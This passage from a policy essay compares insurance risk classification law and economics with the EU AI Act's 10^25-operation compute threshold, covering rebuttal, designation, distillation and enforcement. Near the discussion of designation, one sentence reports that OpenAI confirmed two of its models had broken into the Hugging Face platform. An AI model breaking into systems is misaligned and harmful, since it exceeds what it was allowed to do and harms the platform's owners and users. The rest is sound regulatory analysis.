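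In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court declared the exemption in Article 5(2) invalid from December 21, 2012. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had argued that men and women pose different risks, and that equal treatment does not require treating different cases alike. The Court replied that whether two cases are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. The directive's purpose was to introduce the same premiums for both sexes, so its drafters had already accepted that men and women were comparable. They could have phased in the rule, but an exemption with no end date worked against it.

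This ruling is narrower than *Manhart*. The judges did not decide whether sex-based premiums would have been unlawful without the EU directive, and they set no standard for how accurate a proxy must be.

Their adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had addressed the larger question of whether sex is an acceptable proxy for risk. Her opinion in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010) points out that the European Commission had rejected sex-based premiums in its original proposal and then defended them in court without plausibly explaining the change. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes her criticism of a "sweeping assumption" that sex itself causes the statistical differences, when living conditions and personal habits strongly influence life expectancy. According to Courthouse News, she compared sex to race and thought it "extremely inappropriate" to link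 risk to an inborn trait. Her objections to the proxy would apply to an insurer even where no legislature had asked for equal prices.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) still allow insurers to use traits that affect risk in their own right, even if these correlate with sex. Car insurers, for example, can price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. A ban on one proxy therefore encourages insurers to look for others, which can bring back part of the old price gap.

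### When accuracy is a defence

US state insurance law starts from nearly the opposite idea. Most state statutes forbid "unfair discrimination" between individuals in the same class, as Powell noted in his dissent, and an insurer can usually defend a price difference by showing that it reflects a difference in expected loss. Most states, including Arizona, accepted sex-based mortality tables on that basis, and California had a law requiring price differences by sex. An insurer could therefore lawfully sell an annuity directly with the same $34 gap that was unlawful when an employer arranged it. Under a strict version of the state test, the single rate in the table above is suspect because it charges people with different expected costs the same price.

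Not all state officials have read the phrase that way. In 1984 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld an insurance commissioner's finding that sex-based car premiums were unfairly discriminatory, although the insurer had claims figures to support them. The court let the commissioner take account of the equal rights clause in the state's constitution.

A test based on expected loss would help little in a dispute about training compute, because neither the regulator nor the developer would have claims records.

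### What it costs to ban a proxy

Banning an accurate proxy can leave some people worse off, and economists have tried to work out who they are. In *Categorizing Risks in the Insurance Industry* (1982), Michael Hoy considered a trait that predicts risk imperfectly, so that both groups contain high-risk and low-risk people, in different proportions. The effect of letting insurers use the trait depends on how they compete. In the Rothschild and Stiglitz model, where low-risk customers choose a contract with a deductible, using it may change nothing, because the size of that deductible doesn't depend on how many high-risk people are in the group. If insurers would otherwise sell everyone the same contract, using the trait lowers premiums for the safer group and raises them for the riskier group, including its low-risk members. Hoy therefore could not conclude that classification makes everyone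 better off.

Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow's *The Efficiency Effects of Categorical Discrimination in the Insurance Industry* (1986) asks instead whether the people who gain from classification could compensate those who lose. If insurers can observe the trait at no cost, the winners can. A government could tax the contracts sold to one group and subsidise those sold to the other, leaving nobody worse off than under a ban and some people better off. Insurers can observe sex at almost no cost. When a trait is expensive to observe, the answer is uncertain, because insurers may spend more on sorting customers than the better contracts are worth, as with Finger's mileage checks. The compensation is also hypothetical, so a woman with a smaller annuity gains nothing unless a government actually provides it.

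How much a ban helps the high-cost group depends on whether the low-cost group can leave. *Sex Stereotyping and Statistics* describes a pension plan that must offer men and women the same annuity, or the same lump sum instead. A man can take the lump sum and buy a larger annuity elsewhere at men's rates, while a woman does better to stay. If every man in the fund with the $100,000 pensions did this, only women would remain, and the fund could pay them $5,450 a year, the same as before the ban. A paper published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, which credits the economist Mark Pauly, describes the same outcome in health insurance, where high-risk customers pay what they would have paid anyway if all the low-risk ones drop out. If some low-risk customers stay, the high-risk ones can still gain.

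Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild estimated these effects in *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* (2009) for Britain, where the law at the time required people to turn tax-favored pension savings into an annuity but let them choose which kind. They used a large British insurer's records to estimate how much mortality varied among people of the same sex. In their model, people are either short-lived or long-lived, and a larger share of men than women are short-lived. They then made assumptions about how people value income at different ages, and calculated which annuities competing insurers would offer with and without a ban on sex-based prices.

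If everyone had to buy one standard annuity, the ban would transfer money from men to women much as in the table above. But insurers in the model can also offer annuities that pay more in the early years and less later. These appeal to people who expect to die sooner, and more men than women choose them. This sorting could undo up to half of the transfer. The ban's efficiency cost was small, well under 1% of retirement savings. It was low partly because people had to buy an annuity, so the estimate is of little use for markets where people can go without insurance. The estimate also comes from a simulation, made before anyone had observed a British ban.

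Guy Thomas, an actuary, argues in *Loss Coverage* (2017) that a moderate amount of adverse selection can be good for society, though most economists consider it harmful. He judges an insurance market mainly by the share of the population's expected losses that insurance covers, and less by the number of people insured. If 800 people each have a 1% chance of a loss in a year and 200 each have a 4% chance, and every loss is the same size, they can expect 16 losses a year, eight in each group. The buyer figures below are invented.

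| Pricing | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Break-even price, as % of cover | Expected losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 400 | 100 | 1% and 4% | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| One price, mild reaction | 300 | 150 | 2% | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| One price, strong reaction | 100 | 130 | 2.7% | 6.2 of 16 (39%) |

If everyone is charged a single price and customers react mildly to the change, the number of insured people falls from 500 to 450, yet insurance covers more of the losses because those who join are the most likely to need it. The ban does harm even by Thomas's measure when customers react strongly. The argument therefore depends on how sensitive low-risk customers are to price, which varies between markets. The measure also does not account for the low-risk people who now pay twice as much or go without cover.

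Similarly, in the example of ten invented AI models, a rule that moved the three safer models out of the heavily regulated class and the one at $12 million into it would cover fewer models but a larger share of the expected harm.

### Rival accounts of fairness

Even a precise estimate of these costs would not show whether a ban is fair. Insurers usually consider a premium fair if it matches the customer's expected loss plus a share of the expenses, which actuaries call *actuarial fairness*. On this view, banning an accurate proxy is unfair because it makes low-risk people pay for others. Supporters of *community rating*, in which everyone pays the same price, answer that nobody should pay more for a trait they can't control. They can also point out that insurers don't charge each person their own expected loss. For example, a woman with serious heart disease who buys an annuity at women's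 rates is paying for the longevity of healthier women.

Kenneth Abraham's *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* argues that pricing risk accurately conflicts especially sharply with spreading losses when losses vary by race, sex or age, because people already distrust classification by those traits. Which aim should take priority may depend on the kind of insurance. The law review comment on *Manhart* argues for requiring equal prices for men and women in employers' group plans, where workers can't choose their cover, but for letting insurers price by sex in individually bought policies.

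Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), defends generalisation against the complaint that it fails to treat people as individuals. He argues that examining each person relies on generalisations too. A doctor who reads a test result, for example, predicts one patient's future from what happened to other patients with similar results. But Schauer accepts that a society may forbid even accurate uses of race and sex, because people have long given them more weight than the evidence justified. If he is right, *Manhart* is easier to defend as a rule against classifying people by sex than as a rule against judging individuals by group averages.

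In *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath rejects the main arguments that risk-based premiums are unjust. But he also thinks the usual defences of them go too far, because they would give insurers more freedom than almost any country allows. He would presume that an insurer may charge according to risk, but allow other considerations to override this. A legislature that wants to ban a proxy would then have to give a reason beyond the fact that it is inaccurate for some people.

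There is also an egalitarian case for risk-based pricing, which is that equal premiums may not help people who are badly off. In a 1980 discussion published by the Society of Actuaries, actuaries argued that equal annuity rates would help wealthy women and harm poor men, and that equal life insurance rates would harm poor women. Women live longer on average, which makes annuities for them more expensive and life insurance cheaper. A tax on high incomes can take money from the wealthy directly, whereas equal premiums transfer money according to who buys insurance and how long they live. This argument is weaker if governments don't redistribute income, because an equal premium may then be the only help a high-risk person gets.

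### Four questions to ask of any proxy

The cases and theories above suggest four questions that apply outside insurance, though some matter less when the members of a class are AI models. Developers are not a protected group, no civil rights law entitles a model to individual treatment, and a company in the heavily regulated class faces far less stigma than people have faced when classified by race or sex.

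Kokott, like Stone in Massachusetts, objected that people were paying for something they could not change. American law has not applied this objection consistently. It let pension plans take account of age, which nobody chooses either, perhaps because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. The objection has little force against a compute threshold, because a developer chooses how much compute to use and knows the rules before it starts. But this choice also lets a developer put itself in the class with fewer duties.

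Whether a trait causes the loss or only accompanies it matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because a mere correlation can change when conditions do. In the United States, women's advantage in life expectancy at 65 grew from 0.66 years in 1900 to 4.33 years in 1980. Biology can hardly have changed that much in 80 years, so habits and living conditions probably account for most of the increase, which supports Kokott's view. Compute is a better proxy than sex in this respect because extra training makes a model more capable, although capability is less closely tied to harm.

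Not every member of a class can show that it is an exception. A healthy woman of 65 can't prove that she will die early, but smokers and people with serious illnesses can document a reason to expect a shorter life, and some insurers pay them larger annuities. AI developers can offer test results, and EU law lets the provider of a model above its threshold argue that the model does not belong in the class. Claiming an exception is worthwhile only if the proof costs less than complying with the duties. Allowing exceptions also corrects only false positives, since no developer below a threshold has a reason to volunteer that its model is unusually dangerous.

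The fairness of a classification depends partly on whether its burden falls on people who are already worse off. Sex-based contributions reduced the take-home pay of women, who already earned less than men on average. The actuaries' example of wealthy women and poor men shows that the answer can differ within a class, so it helps to know who is misclassified before deciding whom a rule protects. The closest equivalent for AI thresholds is the burden on smaller developers, who have fewer staff to carry out the same duties. A company's size is a weaker claim to protection than a person's poverty, and exempting small developers would shift risk to the people their models might harm.

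## The European Union's 10^25 presumption

The EU's AI Act lets the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations argue that the model doesn't belong in the heavily regulated class. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models below the threshold to that class. By contrast, the pension funds in *Manhart* and *Norris* gave no woman the chance to show that she would probably die early.

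### How a model enters the class

The Act, passed in 2024, first separates general-purpose models from the rest. Its definition depends on whether a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a simpler indicator. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. Exceptions are possible in both directions. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose.

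The Commission chose 10^23 operations because that is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It preferred compute to parameter count because compute reflects both model size and the amount of data. One model it gives as an example has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, because the developer used 36 trillion tokens.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is usually the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Systemic risk means a risk that comes with the most advanced abilities and could cause widespread harm, for example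 to public health, security or fundamental rights.

Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission can also designate a particular model if it decides that the model has equivalent abilities or impact.

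A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so a notification may be due before training ends. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider still has to track the total, because later training can push it over the threshold.

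A provider can argue with its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and must give reasons. Before rejecting them, it must let the provider respond to a draft decision.

For designation, the Commission uses seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
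- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Market impact is only one of the criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment of all of them.

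The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure without a new law, through a *delegated act*, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51 requires it to act when better algorithms or hardware make a change necessary.

### Which operations count

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning after the main training run. Every operation counts equally, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic. Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only informed their staff.

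The hardest cases involve *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer has to count the operations that produced those outputs, including outputs it threw away, unless the data are public. It does not have to count the operations that trained the existing model.

Training a new model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations. If an older model with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 2 × 10^24. The total is then 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the older model instead generated three trillion tokens and the developer kept only one trillion, generating them took 6 × 10^24 operations and the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. On a literal reading of the guidelines, publishing the generated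 data would bring the total back down to 6 × 10^24. The operations used to train the older model, perhaps 10^26, don't count in any of these cases.

The exclusion is convenient for providers, who may not know how much compute went into another company's model. But it weakens the argument that a developer can get below the threshold only by making a less capable model, since the new model may have acquired much of the older model's ability. The Commission can still designate such a model.

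Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

The Commission treats a company that adapts another company's model as the provider of a new model if the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 4 × 10^24. If the company can't determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. Above that level, the adapted model is also in the heavily regulated class, and the company must notify the Commission.

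The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few adaptations reached that limit in 2025. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little. The rule also leaves a gap just under the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the addition is only 22% of the original, below the one-third limit, so the second company is not a provider, and the first does not have to count another company's work. The one-third limit is only an indicator, so the Commission could decide otherwise in a clear case.

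### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best argument for the EU's design, which is that compute tracks ability, costs little to check and is available before training ends, so regulators can use it to choose which models to examine closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, takes the same position. Under its approach, crossing a threshold could trigger scrutiny, such as notification and testing, but compute alone would not determine which safeguards a developer needs. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support.

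A threshold can be useful even when it misclassifies many models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 general-purpose models are dangerous, and 40 models are above the threshold, including 15 of the dangerous ones. A regulator that examines those 40 finds one dangerous model for every 2.7 examinations. If it picked 40 models at random, it would expect to find fewer than one in total. Examining the other 960 would take 192 examinations for each further dangerous model. A regulator with limited staff should therefore start with the models above the threshold, even though 25 of the 40 are false positives.

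The AI Act follows this logic fairly closely. A provider's duties to address a model's risks depend largely on what its assessment finds, and the Commission wants the measures to be proportionate. A provider whose model proves harmless should have little to fix, but it still has to pay for the evaluations, security and incident reporting. A false positive therefore costs more than it would under a rule that only required notification.

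A regulator that closely examines only the models above the threshold can clear the 25 harmless ones there but will miss the five dangerous ones below it. The first-filter argument therefore works only if the regulator has another way to find those five, which in the EU is designation.

### A fixed threshold and a growing class

Few models passed the 10^25 threshold at first. In an early Q&A on the Act, the European Commission said that a handful of companies made these models and estimated that reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold worldwide. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months.

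Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. They expected more models to cross it each year than the year before. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the class, while protecting trade secrets, but no list appears to be public yet. Outsiders therefore have to rely on compute estimates, because many developers don't disclose the figures.

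The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the unit stayed that size, the forecast would mean roughly three to eight models for each member of the unit. The real workload should be lighter, since not every model will reach the EU market and one company's models often share safety procedures.

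Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. For a class limited to models within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A class of that size would be much easier for the AI Office to supervise. A moving threshold would also be closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, because the standard set by "the most advanced models" rises over time. As the leading models' training compute rises further above 10^25, more of the models just above that fixed threshold will fail to meet the definition.

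Whether the threshold should rise depends on what it is for. It should rise with the largest training runs if models are dangerous because they can do things that no earlier model could, but it should fall if a model is dangerous once it can help someone build a weapon, because better methods reduce the compute needed for that ability. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using 3.7 × 10^23. A threshold that low would cover far more models than the AI Office could examine. Society may also learn to defend itself against older abilities, which is a reason to let the threshold rise, but defences against some threats, such as new pathogens, may take years to build.

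Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. The version of the Act dated July 27, 2026, which included a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, still gave 10^25. A review may be under way, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists one among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. Without claims data, the Commission has to rely on forecasts and judgement, and companies could challenge any change that moves them into the class or leaves them there.

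### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that released models before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

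The European Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and to use its formal powers when talks are not enough, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta is a notable exception, as Bertuzzi (2026) pointed out in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

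The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. These questions show that the office already knows of some providers in the class. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The number of notifications does not appear to be public, nor does any successful rebuttal or designation.

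Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism in October of the slow pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. Some caution is understandable, since the talks may be improving safety out of public view and any fine could provoke the US government. But without published decisions, a provider can't tell what evidence would get its model out of the class.

### Rebuttal and designation as individual underwriting

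In insurance terms, the presumption is a class rate. Rebuttal and designation are *individual underwriting*, in which an insurer judges an applicant on evidence specific to that applicant.

| | Rebuttal | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Error it can correct | False positive | False negative |
| Who has to make the case | The provider | The Commission |
| What they have to show | The model is not among the most advanced, or presents no systemic risk for another reason | The model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class |
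| Extra duties before the decision | Apply | Do not apply |
| Later review | The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially | The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months |

A provider that wants its model removed from the class has a reason to supply evidence, just as a healthy applicant for life insurance has a reason to take a medical exam. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and recommends adding details of the model's size, data and training methods. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better chance of removal than one at 10^26.

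Safeguards don't help a provider argue that its model should leave the class. The Commission holds that a model with dangerous abilities still poses systemic risks, however well its provider controls them. This position is sensible because a provider whose model left the class would no longer have a duty to maintain the safeguards. It would be as if a fire insurer's discount for sprinklers also ended the inspections that kept them working.

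Probably only some of the companies that qualify will want to rebut the presumption. Suppose that the extra duties cost a small developer €3 million a year, that it plans to sell the model for two years, and that the Commission takes six months to decide. A successful rebuttal would save the remaining 18 months of costs, or €4.5 million. If the evidence costs €500,000, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 11%. A large developer already has a safety team for its best model, so covering a weaker one might add only €300,000 a year. Rebuttal would then save at most €450,000, less than the cost of the evidence. These figures are invented, but large developers probably do have less to gain from rebuttal than small ones.

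Pride and marketing may also discourage companies from contesting the presumption, since a company that advertises its model as one of the best in the world would have to tell the Commission that it isn't. Companies whose only model above the threshold is well behind the leaders have the most to gain from contesting it, and their number will grow as more models cross the threshold.

The evidence will favour the provider, which chooses the tests and how much effort to put into them. A model can score badly because its developer gave it poor instructions or no tools. The Commission can reverse its acceptance if the information was incomplete or misleading, as an insurer can cancel a policy if the customer gave a false answer when applying. The Commission can also run its own tests. New EU rules, published on EUR-Lex, set out how independent experts take part in these tests and how providers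 must give access. Checking a single application should be manageable, so rebuttal is likely to work reasonably well when providers use it.

A weakness of Article 52 is that a provider can contest the presumption only when it notifies the Commission. The article describes no later review for a model that was among the most advanced at that point but has since fallen behind. Only providers of designated models have an explicit right to reassessment.

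A more basic problem with designation is that the provider knows the most about the model and has a strong incentive not to share what it knows. Even providers with a duty to disclose can be reluctant. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that some smaller companies had been forthcoming with the AI Office but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary of training data that the law requires.

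The Commission has some ways around this. It can demand the technical documents, including test results, that providers of general-purpose models must prepare even below 10^25. Providers of free, open-source models below the threshold are exempt from preparing them, but anyone can download and test such a model. The harder cases are closed models whose providers have done little testing, because the documents may then contain nothing alarming.

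Others may supply the evidence. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, companies that build on other firms' models, and complaints from the public. Competitors may be the most useful source. A company that pays for evaluations and security has a commercial reason to report a rival that has an equally capable model but none of those costs, although it also has a reason to exaggerate.

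Counting business users would measure a model's reach rather than its ability. Reach belongs in an estimate of expected loss because a popular model of modest ability can do widespread harm if it fails. But a dangerous model may have few registered users, and people can run an open model on their own computers without registering. The Commission's research centre has published an outside study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues.

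In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had given low priority to further rules on designation. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but it will have less guidance than further rules would provide.

It may also learn of a danger only after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Designating a model after an incident would be a form of experience rating, which can prevent only later accidents.

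Random checks below the threshold would not help much if dangerous models are rare. In the example of 1,000 models, five of the 960 below the threshold are dangerous, and testing 30 of those 960 at random would miss all five about 85% of the time. The Commission would do better to start with the models that score highest for their size on public benchmarks, and with those distilled from a model already in the class. Annex XIII already allows it to consider benchmark results, so it would not need a new law.

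## Models with equal training compute and unequal risk

The number of dangerous models that fall below the EU's threshold depends on how closely training compute tracks risk. For compute to track risk, it has to predict what a model can do, which in turn has to predict how much harm the model is likely to cause. Researchers have fairly good data on how well compute predicts capabilities but very little on how well capabilities predict harm.

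### How well compute predicts ability

No single test can compare AI models over many years, because the best models soon get nearly every question right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, to place models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and more able models should score higher, along an S-shaped curve. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled, regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

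Ability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Across all the models with compute estimates, k is about 0.22, so ten times as much compute goes with an increase of 0.22 × ln 10, or 0.51. That overstates the effect of compute alone, because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, where the models in each family differ in size but were trained with the same methods. In these families k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute added only 0.39.

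The 95% confidence interval for the overall k, 0.19 to 0.24, gives a rough idea of how good the fit is. If Ho and colleagues calculated the interval in the usual way, k is about 17 times its standard error. In a simple regression on n models, the share of variance explained is t² ÷ (t² + n − 2), where t is that ratio. The share would be about 63% with compute estimates for all 179 models, and about 75% with estimates for only 100 of them. A correlation of 0.8 would give 64%, so compute is a respectable proxy for ability over the whole range of models.

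Regulators need to sort models near a threshold, and compute is much less useful for that than for separating GPT-5 from a model a thousand times smaller. Suppose compute explains 70% of the variance in risk across all models, and the standard deviation of log compute among models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is a quarter of that across all models. If the unexplained variation is the same everywhere, compute explains only about 13% of the variance in risk among those models. Similarly, height predicts weight quite well across a whole school but poorly within one class of ten-year-olds.

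These percentages depend on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI ability has equal intervals, so a step from 1.6 to 1.8 may not be as large as one from 2.4 to 2.6. Stretching the top of the scale would change the variance shares but not how the models rank.

Comparing pairs of models avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the scale, and its o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, scores 2.28. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives a best guess that o1 began as GPT-4o and that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original compute. At the rate in the Llama families, a developer using unchanged methods would need about 21 times as much compute to gain the same 0.51 points. Anthropic's index shows a similar gap, with GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5,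 according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

Another pair of models differs greatly in training compute but hardly at all in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute. GPT-5 still scored slightly higher, 2.65 against 2.51. A compute threshold set between the two would have put Grok 4 in the heavily regulated class but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

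The published trends may also miss some of the spread, because compute data are scarcest for the models that regulators care about most. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 did better than older models trained with the same compute, but it left out many of the best models, including o1, because they had no compute estimates. A contributor to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* makes the same point about closed models, especially recent ones, whose developers keep the parameters private.

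### Why models with equal compute differ

Much of the spread comes from algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also grouped models whose training compute was within about 40% of a fixed level and found that the best ability in each group rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of about 0.4. At the median rate, two leading models trained with equal compute and released two years apart would differ by about 0.8 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3.

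Some of these improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. As a hypothetical example, the design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and 75% in a run of 10^25. If many methods behave this way, the average improvement overstates how much small developers benefit from the industry's progress.

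Better data also raise efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data sets of each year and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold. The experiments covered only the first stage of training, at a scale where some newer methods help little, so both estimates may be right for the models they describe.

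That first stage, called *pretraining*, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to good results. This can improve a model substantially with much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which got 10% of the questions right on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 rounds. All of its reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Adding the two stages together gives the correct total but treats an operation in one as equal to an operation in the other.

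Companies also adopted reinforcement learning at different times. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the release of models like o1. In a November 2026 addition to a 2024 thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that this acceleration came from OpenAI alone, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic had caught up in large-scale reinforcement learning, though others attribute the later change to AI help with research. If the blogger is right, two companies with equal compute in early 2025 could have produced quite different models.

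A model can gain ability from another model, called its teacher, through distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta later used Llama 4 Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models. The European guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher, so two models can have the same official compute total even if one had a strong teacher and the other had none.

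Some of a model's ability comes from computation done after training. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. A user who has the same model work through 10 million tokens on one hard problem uses 2 × 10^18, or 10,000 times as many. That is about a five-millionth of 10^25, and no developer could include it in a training total because it depends on how much each user is willing to pay. Part of o1's advantage over GPT-4o comes from this extra computation, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

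Software around a model also adds to what it can do. Epoch AI's examples include o3, which did much better with tools than without, and Claude Code, a product that lets Anthropic's models work with a programmer's files and run other programs. A regulator who tests a model without tools and with little computation may badly underestimate what customers can do with it.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

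When efficiency rises sixfold a year, the time it takes for the compute behind a given ability to fall tenfold is:

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 15 months

About 15 months after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a model trained with 10^25 would match it, and about 15 months after that, so would one trained with 10^24. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that, at constant compute, ability rises by about 0.3 points a year on their scale. Over three years that is 0.9 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and o3. A developer who stayed just below a fixed threshold for three years could make that much progress and remain in the lightly regulated class.

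President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. The table shows how much compute a developer using October 2023 methods would need to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in December 2026.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall in compute | Compute needed with 2023 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 9 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.9 × 10^28 |
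| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The twofold rate is the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The twentyfold rate comes from a different regression by Ho and colleagues, who found it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute because methods improved as compute grew. The largest figures are unreliable as literal estimates because they extend a trend far beyond any training run to date. But even at the twofold rate, the 2026 threshold would be nine times as permissive as the 2023 one.

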